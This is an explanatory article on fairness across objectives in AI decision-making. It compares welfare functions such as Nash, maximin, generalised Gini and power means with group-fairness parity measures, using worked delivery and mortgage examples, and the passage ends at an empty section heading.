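# Fairness across objectives in AI decision-making: welfare criteria and how they differ from group fairness

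## Objectives, users and groups: what can be treated fairly

An AI decision-making system usually serves several aims or several people at once, and a gain for one can be a loss for another. Fairness across objectives means that the system does reasonably well on all of them, instead of very well on some and badly on the rest. Researchers score each objective separately and combine the scores with a welfare function, a formula that produces a single number and usually favours balanced scores. Group fairness instead requires outcomes or error rates to be equal, or nearly so, between demographic groups such as women and men. Both requirements can apply to the same system, which may meet only one of them.

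Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem of balance with an imaginary logistics company that puts a learning agent in charge of its deliveries and rewards it for each one completed. The number of deliveries goes up, but some days later customers in certain places complain that their service has become much worse, and another week of learning changes nothing. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, the agent neglects other places instead. It keeps serving tightly packed addresses because they yield many deliveries, and therefore more reward, for little effort.

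### Lists of scores and the weighted sum

The company's agent uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns by trial and error from rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the total reward it collects in one run, or episode. The return is usually a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, so its return is also a list, with one number per objective. For the delivery company, the list could have one number for each customer.

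Lists of scores are harder to rank than single numbers. Scores of 5 and 3 are better than scores of 5 and 2, but comparing them objective by objective doesn't determine whether 5 and 3 are better than 3 and 6. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no objective can be improved without making another worse. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, an early call to train reinforcement learning systems on welfare functions from economics, Weng (2019) gave three reasons why Pareto optimality is not enough to choose an outcome: the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes may be extremely large, an autonomous system can carry out only one of them, and the definition contains no notion of fairness. For example, a policy that serves one district very well and another not at all may still be Pareto-optimal.

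The simplest way to pick one outcome is to use a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Fan and colleagues object that this can favor a lopsided policy. With equal weights, a policy that gives one user 10 and another 0 has a total of 10, so the weighted sum favors it over a policy that gives each of them 4, for a total of 8.

Changing the weights need not help. Suppose that the mirror image, 0 for one user and 10 for the other, is also possible, and let the weights be 1 − w and w. The three outcomes then score 10(1 − w), 10w and 4. For any w, one of the lopsided outcomes scores at least 5, so no weights select 4 and 4, although that outcome is Pareto-optimal. As w passes one half, the choice jumps from serving only one user to serving only the other, which is what happened to the delivery company. Weng states the general result that no weights can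 select a Pareto-optimal outcome that lies off the convex hull, which roughly means one that some mixture of other outcomes would beat. (Tossing a coin between the lopsided outcomes gives each user 5 on average, though whether fairness on average is good enough is a separate question.) Weighted sums do not always fail in this way. They give up balance when it would lower the total too much, but if the even outcome were 6 and 6, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

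The loss in average performance from optimising for fairness varies in practice. Weng tested it on a simulated road junction with eight lanes. One agent was trained in the standard way to reduce waiting times across all lanes together, and another was trained with a welfare function that gives the most weight to the worst-off lane. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 420.72 simulator steps with the standard agent and 427.05 with the welfare-trained agent. The welfare-trained agent's average was 1.5 per cent longer, but its waits were much more even across lanes. Weng presented these results as preliminary, and a single junction is weak evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere.

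### What an objective can stand for

The numbers in the list can represent three kinds of objective. An objective may be a criterion, such as travel time or comfort. It may be an individual user, whose score measures how well the system serves that person. Or it may be a group of people, such as the residents of a district, the drivers in a lane or the members of a demographic group.

From the start, researchers offered the same mathematics for criteria and for users. Weng wrote that an objective could be either a criterion, such as power consumption or monetary gain, or the welfare of one user or stakeholder, and focused on users because questions of fairness arise there. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, made the same distinction, giving length, cost and duration as examples of criteria, and added that for multiple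 users "finding balanced solutions amounts to finding fair solutions". The objectives in their experiments corresponded only loosely to users. They were two species (sea otters and the abalone they eat), four roads at a junction, and 16 hosts on a shared computer network. Fan and colleagues also interpreted the scores as users' utilities, but they mention balancing a self-driving car's speed and its passengers' comfort as an application.

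Recent papers still switch freely between the readings. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, refer to "objectives or users" and give equal treatment of demographic groups in healthcare as an example of fairness. They then test their methods on the same two species, on a grid where an agent gathers gold, gems and stones, and on an online shop that has to spread its advertisements over seven products. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, allow objectives to be stakeholders, resource types or user groups, and place fairness "at the user (objective) level" in tests that include species and crops. In their crop test, an agent trained only on total reward collected about 700 units, and all but a fraction of one unit came from one of the four crops. This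 harvest is uneven, but it is unfair only if someone depended on the other three crops.

The reading matters because people can have claims. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, build on the philosopher John Broome's account, in which a claim is a duty owed to the person herself and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In one of their examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so Romeo should repay half of each debt: 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. A system that balanced the sums of money would instead pay 20 to each, which clears Abram's debt and covers a third of Benvolio's. Balance gives the fair answer here only if the scores record the share of each claim that Romeo satisfies, and only because the claims are equally strong. Siddique and colleagues (2020) explicitly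 make a similar assumption, that all objectives are equal and should therefore receive the same treatment. That seems a reasonable default when the objectives represent users of a public service, but it is a substantial judgement when they are travel time and comfort, because comfort, unlike a person, has no claims.

Trade-offs between objectives also differ from trade-offs between people in who is compensated. A passenger who puts up with a rough ride in order to arrive early bears the discomfort and also gets the benefit. When one customer waits so that another can have a parcel sooner, the customer who waits gets nothing in return. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, applies to a whole society the reasoning that suits a single life. Utilitarians reply that counting everybody's interests equally already respects each person,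 and that anyone who supports redistributive taxes accepts some uncompensated losses. How much balance between people is worth therefore remains an open question, but this dispute does not arise when the trade-off is between the speed and comfort of one passenger's journey.

Balancing criteria therefore has to be justified on practical grounds. A fast car that is unbearable to ride in may be of little use to anyone. Designers may not know which criterion their customers care about most, and a balanced design hedges against that uncertainty. Engineers also use compromise programming, which generally looks for the outcome closest to an ideal point. The user's own preferences override all of these reasons. A passenger about to miss a train may want speed and no comfort at all, and providing that treats nobody unfairly.

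Groups are a harder case because, as Wintein and Heilmann argue, a group can have a claim of its own, and satisfying it does not necessarily satisfy the claims of its members. In their example, Anna worked one day a week and Beta three on a joint project that is now worth 20. Together they have a claim to the whole 20, and any division of the full sum between them satisfies it, even one that leaves Anna with nothing. Anna's own claim supports a share of 5. Similarly, a district's average delivery rate can be high while some streets get no deliveries.

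### Equal rates between groups

Group fairness in machine learning commonly starts from a yes-or-no decision and compares rates across groups. Shah names three main measures in the lecture slides *Fair Classification*. In the notation of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), D = 1 means a positive decision, Y = 1 means the person actually has the quality in question (for example, would repay a loan), and A is the person's group.

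- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: P(D=1 | A) is equal for both values of A. The same share of each group gets a positive decision.
- Equalised odds: P(D=1 | Y, A) is equal for both values of A, once when Y = 1 and again when Y = 0. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a positive decision, and likewise among people who would not.
- Predictive rate parity, or predictive parity: P(Y=1 | D=1, A) is equal for both values of A. Among people who get a positive decision, the same share of each group would repay.

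Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a hypothetical bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applicants before looking at any of them closely. Of the 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay on time, as do 200 of the 2,000 young workers. The table shows three ways to screen them. The counts for equalised odds and demographic parity are from Bargh and colleagues, and the rows for predictive rate parity use a different number of young non-repayers who pass.

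| Measure that holds | Applicants | Repayers who pass | Non-repayers who pass | Share of the whole group that passes | Repayers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Experienced | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 43% | 54% |
| Equalised odds | Young | 140 of 200 (70%) | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 34% | 21% |
| Demographic parity | Experienced | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 30% | 78% |
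| Demographic parity | Young | 140 of 200 (70%) | 460 of 1,800 (26%) | 30% | 23% |
| Predictive rate parity | Experienced | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 30% | 78% |
| Predictive rate parity | Young | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 of 1,800 (2%) | 9% | 78% |

All of these screenings pass 70 per cent of the repayers in both groups, so they all satisfy equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalised odds. Each still satisfies only one of the three measures. The share of young workers who pass is 34 per cent in one screening and 9 per cent in another.

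A screening that meets equalised odds passes two groups at different rates unless the groups repay at the same rate or the screening passes repayers and non-repayers equally often, which makes it no better than chance. To see why, let p be the share of a group that repays, TPR the rate at which repayers pass and FPR the rate at which non-repayers pass. The share of the group that passes is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their pass rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). For the bank, that is (0.333 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 9 percentage points. Shah extends the result to every pair of the three measures, showing that no two can hold together except in degenerate cases. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. As Bargh and colleagues recount, its design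 met predictive parity, but a later study found that it wrongly flagged African American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly flagged white defendants as low-risk more often.

None of the three measures protects individuals as such. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) explains, using hiring as an example, that a measure based only on group membership ignores everything else about an applicant, so it cannot detect unfair treatment of one person. Conversely, measures of fairness between individuals cannot guarantee fairness between groups. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "fairness" in senses that fit neither category. For example, *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) cites a 2017 rule by Jabbari and colleagues, under which an agent may favour one action over another only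 if the favoured action leads to a higher long-term reward.

A parity measure also differs from a welfare function in that it compares one group's rate with another's without valuing the level. A bank that rejects every applicant therefore satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds. A welfare function ranks outcomes by the scores themselves, so if the scores record what applicants gain, it places that bank at or near the bottom. But a welfare function can miss disparities between groups that have no score. A delivery company could even out its service across all districts and still serve one ethnic group worse in every district. This leaves open what counts as equitable under each welfare function, and whether balancing a system's objectives protects the demographic groups among the people it serves.

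## Welfare functions and the idea of equity in each

Suppose the delivery company has two customers and can choose between three policies. Policy A gives the customers scores of 10 and 1, policy B gives them 6 and 4, and policy C gives them 4.5 each. All three are Pareto-optimal, because any switch makes one customer worse off. The total falls from 11 to 10 to 9 as the scores become more equal. Utilitarian welfare, the sum or average of the scores, is highest for A. Nash welfare, the geometric mean (with two scores, the square root of their product), is highest for B. Maximin welfare, the lowest score, is highest for C.

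### Three properties of a fair welfare function

Siddique and colleagues ask three things of a fair outcome, and each corresponds to a property of the welfare function.

- Efficiency: more is better. Raising one score without lowering another improves the outcome, so the best available outcome is always Pareto-optimal.
- Impartiality: names do not matter. Scores of 10 and 1 are exactly as good as scores of 1 and 10.
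- Equity: the Pigou-Dalton principle holds. If vᵢ > vⱼ, moving an amount ε from i to j improves the outcome for any ε greater than 0 and smaller than the gap vᵢ − vⱼ.

For example, moving 3 from the first customer to the second changes A's scores from 10 and 1 to 7 and 4. The total is still 11, but the gap shrinks from 9 to 3, so the result is better under the principle. Moving 8 would change the scores to 2 and 9. That would also be an improvement, even though the second customer would then have the higher score, because the gap would shrink to 7.

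Efficiency rules out measures of inequality alone. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) lists several, including the Gini coefficient and the range of the scores divided by their average. Giving both customers 1 is as good as giving both 4.5 by any of these measures.

Utilitarian welfare is efficient and impartial, but transfers between people don't change it, because scores of 10 and 1 have the same total as 7 and 4. It therefore meets the equity requirement in Cousins (2021), *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, which is only that a transfer to the worse-off never make things worse. It fails the stricter version from Fan and colleagues, which requires an actual improvement. Both versions concern transfers of scores. If the scores measure well-being, and a parcel does more good for a customer who gets few of them, a utilitarian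 has reason to redistribute parcels, even though transferring well-being itself would leave the total unchanged.

Maximin welfare has the opposite problem, because it depends only on the lowest score. Chen and Hooker trace maximin to Rawls's difference principle, under which inequality is acceptable only as far as it is needed to improve the position of the worst-off. Raising one customer's score from 4.5 to 9 while the other's stays at 4.5 doesn't change maximin welfare. Some transfers from better-off to worse-off customers also leave it unchanged. With three customers, moving 2 from the best-off to the middle one turns (10, 6, 1) into (8, 8, 1), but the lowest score is still 1. Maximin satisfies efficiency and equity only weakly, since it never ranks such changes as harmful but doesn't reward them either.

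Leximin fixes both faults. It compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. It therefore ranks (9, 4.5) above (4.5, 4.5) and (8, 8, 1) above (10, 6, 1). It keeps maximin's absolute priority for the worst-off, so it still prefers C to a policy with scores of 1,000 and 4.4. A tiny change in scores can also reverse its rankings. Scores of 1.0001 and 2 rank above scores of 1 and 10, but scores of 1 and 2 rank below them.

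### What the three properties settle

The three properties alone are enough to rank some policies. Suppose policy D gives the first customer 8 and the second 2. None of the other policies is better than D for both customers, but moving 2 from the first customer to the second turns D into B, which gives them 6 and 4. Every welfare function with the three properties must therefore rank B above D.

Lorenz dominance is a general test for comparisons of this kind. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, written v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎, and take running totals:

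L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎)

One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. B's running totals are 4 and 10, and D's are 2 and 10, so B dominates D. In *The Measurement of Welfare Change*, Bossert and Dutta (2018) recount the standard result in economics that this test ranks one outcome above another exactly when every welfare function with the three properties does.

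The running totals are 1 and 11 for A, 4 and 10 for B, and 4.5 and 9 for C. In any pair of these policies, the one with the higher first total has the lower second total, so none of the three dominates another. A designer who accepts efficiency, impartiality and equity can discard D, but needs another principle to choose between A, B and C.

The designer can also postpone the choice until after training, without fixing exact weights in advance. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to find a set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates, from which a decision-maker then picks one. This set is usually much smaller than the set of Pareto-optimal policies, though it need not be. They applied the method to planning transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where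 the objectives stood for groups of residents.

Because some decision-makers may find the test too strict, Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1 and compare policies on λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v), a weighted average of the sorted scores σ(v) and the running totals L(v). At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance, and at λ = 1 the test compares the sorted scores directly. As λ rises, more unequal policies remain. For instance, a policy with scores of 7 and 2 loses to B for any λ up to one half, but not above that. Someone still has to choose among the remaining policies.

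### Power means, alpha-fairness and Nash welfare

Utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare all belong to one family, the power means, in which a single number p sets how strongly low scores pull the result down:

Mₚ(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), for p other than 0

M₀(v) = (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n)

The power mean equals the average at p = 1 and Nash welfare at p = 0, and it approaches the lowest score as p falls towards −∞. The scores must not be negative. When p is 0 or less, a single zero score makes the mean zero, so Cousins relaxes the efficiency requirement for lists that contain a zero.

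A power mean is in the same units as the scores. It is the score that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual list. Nash welfare is 3.16 for A and 4.90 for B. By this standard A, with its average of 5.5, is only as good as giving each customer 3.16. Cousins connects this with the Atkinson index, an established measure of inequality, by writing a power mean as the average multiplied by one minus the index. For Nash welfare, the index reduces the average by 43 per cent under A, by 2 per cent under B and not at all under C.

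Engineers, particularly in telecommunications, often use alpha-fairness instead. Chen and Hooker give its formula as

W_α(v) = (v₁^(1−α) + … + vₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α), for α of 0 or more, other than 1

W₁(v) = log v₁ + … + log vₙ

With p = 1 − α, alpha-fairness and the power means rank every pair of outcomes identically, because both formulas depend on the same sum of powers and differ only by a transformation that preserves order. At α = 2, which corresponds to p = −1, both rank B first, C second and A last, though their values differ. Alpha-fairness is −1.10 for A, −0.42 for B and −0.44 for C, while the power mean is 1.82, 4.80 and 4.50.

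This family's idea of equity is easiest to see in alpha-fairness, where a small gain for someone with score x adds x^(−α) to welfare per unit. When α = 0, a unit adds the same amount whoever receives it. When α = 1, a unit adds ten times as much if it goes to a customer with a score of 1 rather than 10, and when α = 2 it adds a hundred times as much. In the example, A ranks first for α below about 0.23, B between about 0.23 and 5.7, and C above that. In terms of p, B ranks first between about −4.7 and 0.77.

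Nash welfare, at α = 1, gives equal weight to equal proportional gains, which is why maximising it is also called proportional fairness. Moving from A to B multiplies the second customer's score by 4 and the first customer's by 0.6. The product is 2.4, which is greater than 1, so Nash welfare rises. Moving from B to C multiplies the scores by 1.125 and 0.75. The product is about 0.84, so Nash welfare falls. Nash welfare also has a practical advantage, according to Fan and colleagues, because changing the units of one objective doesn't change which policy is best.

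The sum of logarithms also has a utilitarian reading. If a customer's well-being grows with the logarithm of deliveries, the policy that maximises total well-being also maximises the Nash welfare of deliveries. A designer might therefore choose the same formula out of a preference for equality between people, or out of a belief that each extra delivery does less good than the last. A designer who applies Nash welfare to scores that already include diminishing returns favours the worse-off twice.

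### Generalised Gini welfare and priority by rank

Generalised Gini welfare goes by a person's place in the order. It sorts the scores and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

G_w(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The weights normally add up to 1. Siddique and colleagues explain that the function has all three properties because positive weights make it efficient, sorting makes it impartial, and decreasing weights make transfers to the worse-off increase welfare. The function approaches utilitarian welfare as the weights become equal, and maximin as the first weight approaches 1. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the result is leximin.

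The table gives the value of each function for the three policies.

| Welfare function | A = (10, 1) | B = (6, 4) | C = (4.5, 4.5) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | A |
| Nash | 3.16 | 4.90 | 4.50 | B |
| Maximin | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | C |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.55 and 0.45 | 5.05 | 4.90 | 4.50 | A |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 4.50 | B |
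| Generalised Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.90 | 4.20 | 4.50 | C |

The weights determine how much of a transfer can be lost before it stops raising welfare. The move from A to B takes 4 from the first customer and gives the second 3, so three quarters arrives. The move from B to C takes 1.5 and delivers 0.5, which is one third. With two customers, a transfer to the worse-off one raises generalised Gini welfare if the share that arrives is greater than w₂/w₁, provided the recipient doesn't end up better off than the other customer. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, more than half has to arrive, so only the first move raises welfare. With 0.55 and 0.45, the threshold is 82 per cent and neither move raises welfare. With 0.9 and 0.1, it is 11 per cent and both do.

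Nash welfare has no single limit of this kind, which is the main difference between the two approaches. A small transfer to a worse-off customer raises Nash welfare only if the share that arrives exceeds that customer's score divided by the better-off customer's. This threshold is one tenth starting from A and two thirds starting from B. Under generalised Gini welfare, a customer with a score of 4 gets the same priority over one with 4.1 as over one with 400. Under Nash welfare, that customer gets slightly higher priority than the one with 4.1 and much higher priority than the one with 400.

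The strongest demand for equity treats even a very wasteful transfer to someone worse off as worthwhile. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, notes that adding this demand to the axioms for generalised Gini welfare leads to maximin, which Cousins calls egalitarian welfare. The same paper derives several of the functions from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people judge a society without knowing who they will be in it. Cousins turns this into a game where one player designs a world and an opponent then decides which inhabitant the designer becomes. An unrestricted opponent always picks the worst-off inhabitant, so the designer should maximise the lowest score. If the opponent can only assign a fixed set of probabilities to the inhabitants, the designer should maximise generalised Gini welfare. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 then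 describe someone who expects to be the worse-off customer with probability two thirds. That may be a reasonable degree of caution, but the figure of two thirds doesn't follow from the game.

A system may also score each person on several criteria. Gajdos and Weymark, in *Multidimensional Generalized Gini Indices* (2005), extended the axioms to this case and, with an added separability assumption, obtained a formula that first computes generalised Gini welfare across people for each criterion and then combines the results. The overall result therefore does not depend on whether the same person does badly on every criterion. For example, if two passengers score 5 and 1 on speed, the result is the same whether they score 5 and 1 or 1 and 5 on comfort.

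Chen and Hooker describe two more functions that lie outside both families. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives all parties the same fraction of the most they could have had if nobody else mattered, which here is 10 for the first customer and 4.5 for the second. None of the three policies does this alone, but using A 27 per cent of the time and B otherwise gives average scores of about 7.1 and 3.2, or 71 per cent of each maximum. The other function, due to Hooker and Williams, gives priority to anyone whose score is within a threshold Δ of the lowest:

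W_Δ(v) = (n − 1)Δ + the sum over all parties of max(vᵢ − Δ, v₍₁₎)

At Δ = 0 this is the utilitarian sum, and for very large Δ it ranks outcomes by the lowest score. In the example, it selects A when Δ is below 2 and C when Δ is above 2, and it never ranks B, the compromise, first.

### The axiomatic cases for Gini, power means and Nash

Economists often defend a welfare function by listing conditions, or axioms, and proving that only that function meets them. The three arguments below each support a different function, and each result depends mainly on one axiom.

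Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, made the case for generalised Gini welfare. Bossert and Dutta restate its distinctive condition, known as weak independence of income source. Under this condition, adding the same sorted list to two sorted lists of scores must not change how the two lists rank against each other. Where the order of the scores stays fixed, this forces welfare to be a weighted sum. The transfer principle then makes the weights fall from the lowest score to the highest.

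Nash welfare violates Weymark's condition. It ranks B above A, but if both customers receive 20 more under each policy, the scores become (30, 21) for A and (26, 24) for B. The products are then 630 and 624, so A ranks higher. A supporter of the Gini approach can object that a bonus everyone gets under both policies is irrelevant to the choice. A supporter of Nash welfare can answer that a gap of 9 is serious when the worse-off customer has 1, but much less serious when that customer has 21.

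Bossert and Dutta add an argument based on comparing improvements. Raising one customer from 1 to 2 while the other stays at 10 adds 1.31 to Nash welfare, but raising the same customer from 5 to 6 adds only 0.67. If equal gains at every rank must always count as equal improvements, then welfare must be linear in the sorted scores, and the generalised Ginis are the only linear functions that satisfy the transfer principle. This is a strong reason to use them for tracking progress if one accepts the premise, but anyone who thinks the poorest customer's first unit matters more than a later one will reject that premise.

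Cousins bases the case for power means on a different condition, independence of unconcerned agents. If someone has the same score under two policies, that score should not affect which policy is better. Cousins combines this condition with efficiency, impartiality, continuity (no sudden jumps in the ranking) and a rule that multiplying everyone's scores by the same number does not change the ranking. By the Debreu-Gorman theorem, welfare must then rank outcomes by a sum of logarithms or powers of the scores. Cousins adds two axioms that fix the scale, so that doubling every score doubles welfare and a score of 1 for everyone gives a welfare of 1. Only the power means satisfy all these axioms, and the weak form of the Pigou-Dalton principle restricts p to 1 or less.

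Generalised Gini welfare fails the condition about unconcerned agents. With a third customer and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, B beats A by 2.2 to 1.4 if the third customer scores 0 under both policies, but A beats B by 6.5 to 6.4 if the third customer scores 20 under both. The third customer is unaffected by the choice of policy, but their score changes the ranks of the other two and therefore the weights on their scores. This looks awkward for the Gini approach, whose defenders have to hold that fairness depends on people's relative positions, so the scores of unaffected people do matter.

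In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) argue for Nash welfare in a setting where the options being ranked are policies instead of income distributions. They propose four axioms, which are Pareto optimality, anonymity, continuity and a condition about ratios. The ratio condition applies when two switches between policies have the same proportional effect on each person's average return, though that effect may differ from person to person. Both switches must then count as better, both as worse, or both as neutral. Mandal and Gan prove that, when at least four actions are available in each state, any measure that meets all four axioms ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does.

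For two customers with positive scores, anonymity makes scores of 1 and 2 as good as scores of 2 and 1. Swapping them doubles one customer's score and halves the other's, so by the ratio condition this change must be neutral from any starting point. The same holds for every other factor, so only the product of the scores can matter, and Pareto optimality makes a larger product better. The Pigou-Dalton principle isn't one of the four axioms, but Nash welfare satisfies it because a transfer that narrows a gap always raises the product.

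Maximin fails the ratio condition, since it prefers C to B but would prefer B if the second customer's scores were twice as large under every policy. Mandal and Gan show that generalised Gini welfare also fails it, whatever the weights. The next table compares the functions. The entries for Nash welfare and the other power means assume scores above zero, with p finite and below 1.

| Welfare function | More is always better | Transfers to the worse-off always help | Unconcerned people never matter | Adding the same sorted list never matters | Only ratios matter | Continuous |
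|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other power means | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Mandal and Gan also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on accepting their axioms. With n people, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each person at least 1/n of their average score under the maximin policy. Suppose the company can alternate at random between only two policies, C and one with scores of 100 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the company uses the lopsided policy 62 per cent of the time. The second customer then averages about 2.33, just over half of the 4.5 under C. The guarantee is useful for two people, but with a hundred people it falls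 to 1 per cent of each person's maximin score.

These theorems are useful for showing what each formula assumes, but weaker as reasons to choose one. Mandal and Gan present their axioms as ones that any fair measure must satisfy, but someone who doubts that gains should be measured proportionally will doubt the ratio condition for the same reason. Weymark's condition and the one about unconcerned agents both seem reasonable, but with three or more people, no continuous welfare function that always rewards transfers can satisfy both. Two of the three arguments also narrow the choice only to a family of functions. Cousins's axioms do not determine p, and Bossert and Dutta say that there are no firm ethical reasons to prefer one generalised Gini function to another.

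### Malfare: adding up losses instead of gains

Machine learning systems often minimise a loss, such as an error rate, instead of maximising a benefit. For these systems Cousins defines malfare, a single number for how badly off people are overall, which the system should minimise. Most of the axioms carry over unchanged, but the Pigou-Dalton principle has to be reversed so that evening out losses never increases malfare. The fair malfare functions are again power means, but with p of 1 or more. At p = 1 malfare is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the largest loss.

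Losses can be turned into gains by subtracting them from a ceiling, but the choice of ceiling can change which option maximises welfare. Suppose the company records how far each customer falls short of a score of 10. The losses are (0, 9) under A, (4, 6) under B and (5.5, 5.5) under C. Subtracting them from 10 gives back the original scores, and Nash welfare selects B. Subtracting them from 100 gives (100, 91), (96, 94) and (94.5, 94.5), and Nash welfare selects A, although the losses are the same.

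Cousins shows that this is a general problem. As the ceiling rises, every power mean behaves more like the plain average, and the concern for the worse-off fades. Some common losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so no ceiling may always be high enough. Only the utilitarian and maximin cases avoid these problems. Malfare is computed directly from the losses, so it needs no ceiling. At p = 2 it is 6.36 for A, 5.10 for B and 5.50 for C, so B is best.

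Malfare is also easier to estimate from a sample. Suppose members of one group always gain 1, while members of another gain 1 with a probability of one in 10,000 and otherwise gain nothing. Nash welfare for the two groups is √0.0001, or 0.01. A sample of 1,000 people from the second group will contain no gains about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate of Nash welfare will be zero. This error is a hundred times larger than the error in the second group's estimated average gain. By contrast, the error in fair malfare is never greater than the largest error in any group's estimated loss.

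Cousins tried the approach on a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier minimised malfare over five racial groups, each weighted by its share of the population. At p = 1 it performed poorly for small and marginalised groups. Raising p first helped mainly the Black group, which had a high loss and made up 9.6 per cent of the population. The Native American group had an even higher loss but made up only 1 per cent, and its loss fell sharply only at larger values of p. Losses on the training data generally rose for the white and Asian groups. Results on new data also improved for most of the high-loss groups, but less reliably for the smallest, where the classifier had only about 400 people to learn from.

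### Choosing when the axioms leave the choice open

How much the choice of p matters depends on the policies available. In the example, p can vary between −4.7 and 0.77 without changing the chosen policy, but moving it from 0.76 to 0.78 replaces B with A and cuts the second customer's score from 4 to 1. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes in p can also produce very different policies in reinforcement learning. They add that most earlier work assumed a value for p.

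Their alternative is to compute a small portfolio of policies. For every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve a chosen fraction, say 90 per cent, of the highest welfare possible at that p. A few policies can cover the whole range because a power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's welfare at one value of p is at least 90 per cent of the best possible at a higher value, it also meets the standard at every p in between. The bound on the number of policies needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest rewards and doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders.

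Kim and colleagues tested this in three domains, including a health programme with too few staff to contact everyone who might benefit. Three policies were enough to guarantee 60 per cent of the best possible welfare at every p, and their effects differed by age and level of education. The guarantee is loose, but staff can compare three policies and see who gains under each, which is easier than debating which exponent to use.

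For the delivery company, B alone would be a good portfolio. Its welfare is 91 per cent of the best possible under the average and 89 per cent under maximin, and it never falls below 89 per cent for any p in between or any set of generalised Gini weights. By comparison, A achieves only 22 per cent of the best possible under maximin, and C achieves 82 per cent under the average. A company that cannot decide which welfare function is ethically right could therefore choose B and lose little welfare under any of them, as long as the two customers' scores are comparable.

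## Units and starting points: comparing objectives that measure different things

The delivery company can compare its two customers because it counts parcels for both, but speed and comfort have no common unit. Suppose A, B and C are now driving styles for a self-driving car, where the first score measures speed and the second is the passengers' comfort rating out of 5. Style A scores 10 for speed and 1 for comfort, so comfort looks like the worse-off objective. If the passengers rate the same ride out of 50 instead, comfort also scores 10 and the two objectives look equal.

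The ideas of a worst-off objective and of a transfer therefore make sense only if the scores share a unit and a zero. Policy B, with scores of 6 and 4, ranked above policy D, with 8 and 2, because moving 2 points from D's first score to its second, comfort, produces B. If comfort is instead rated out of 50, D scores 8 and 20 and B scores 6 and 40. Going from D to B now reduces the lower score from 8 to 6, and neither policy Lorenz-dominates the other.

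The table shows which policy each welfare function selects when only the second score changes. The Gini weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Welfare function | Original scores | Second score multiplied by 10 | 10 added to second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | A | C | A |
| Nash | B | B | A |
| Maximin | C | A | A |
| Generalised Gini | B | C | A |

Changing an objective's unit doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks policies, because multiplying one objective by 10 multiplies the product by 10 for every policy. Changing its zero point can change the ranking. After we add 10 to the second objective, moving from A to B multiplies the second score by only 1.27 instead of 4, which no longer makes up for the fall in the first score from 10 to 6. The average keeps the same ranking after this kind of change, because adding 10 to one objective raises every policy's average by 5, but changing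 the unit changes how much that objective counts.

### Rescaling a reward in practice

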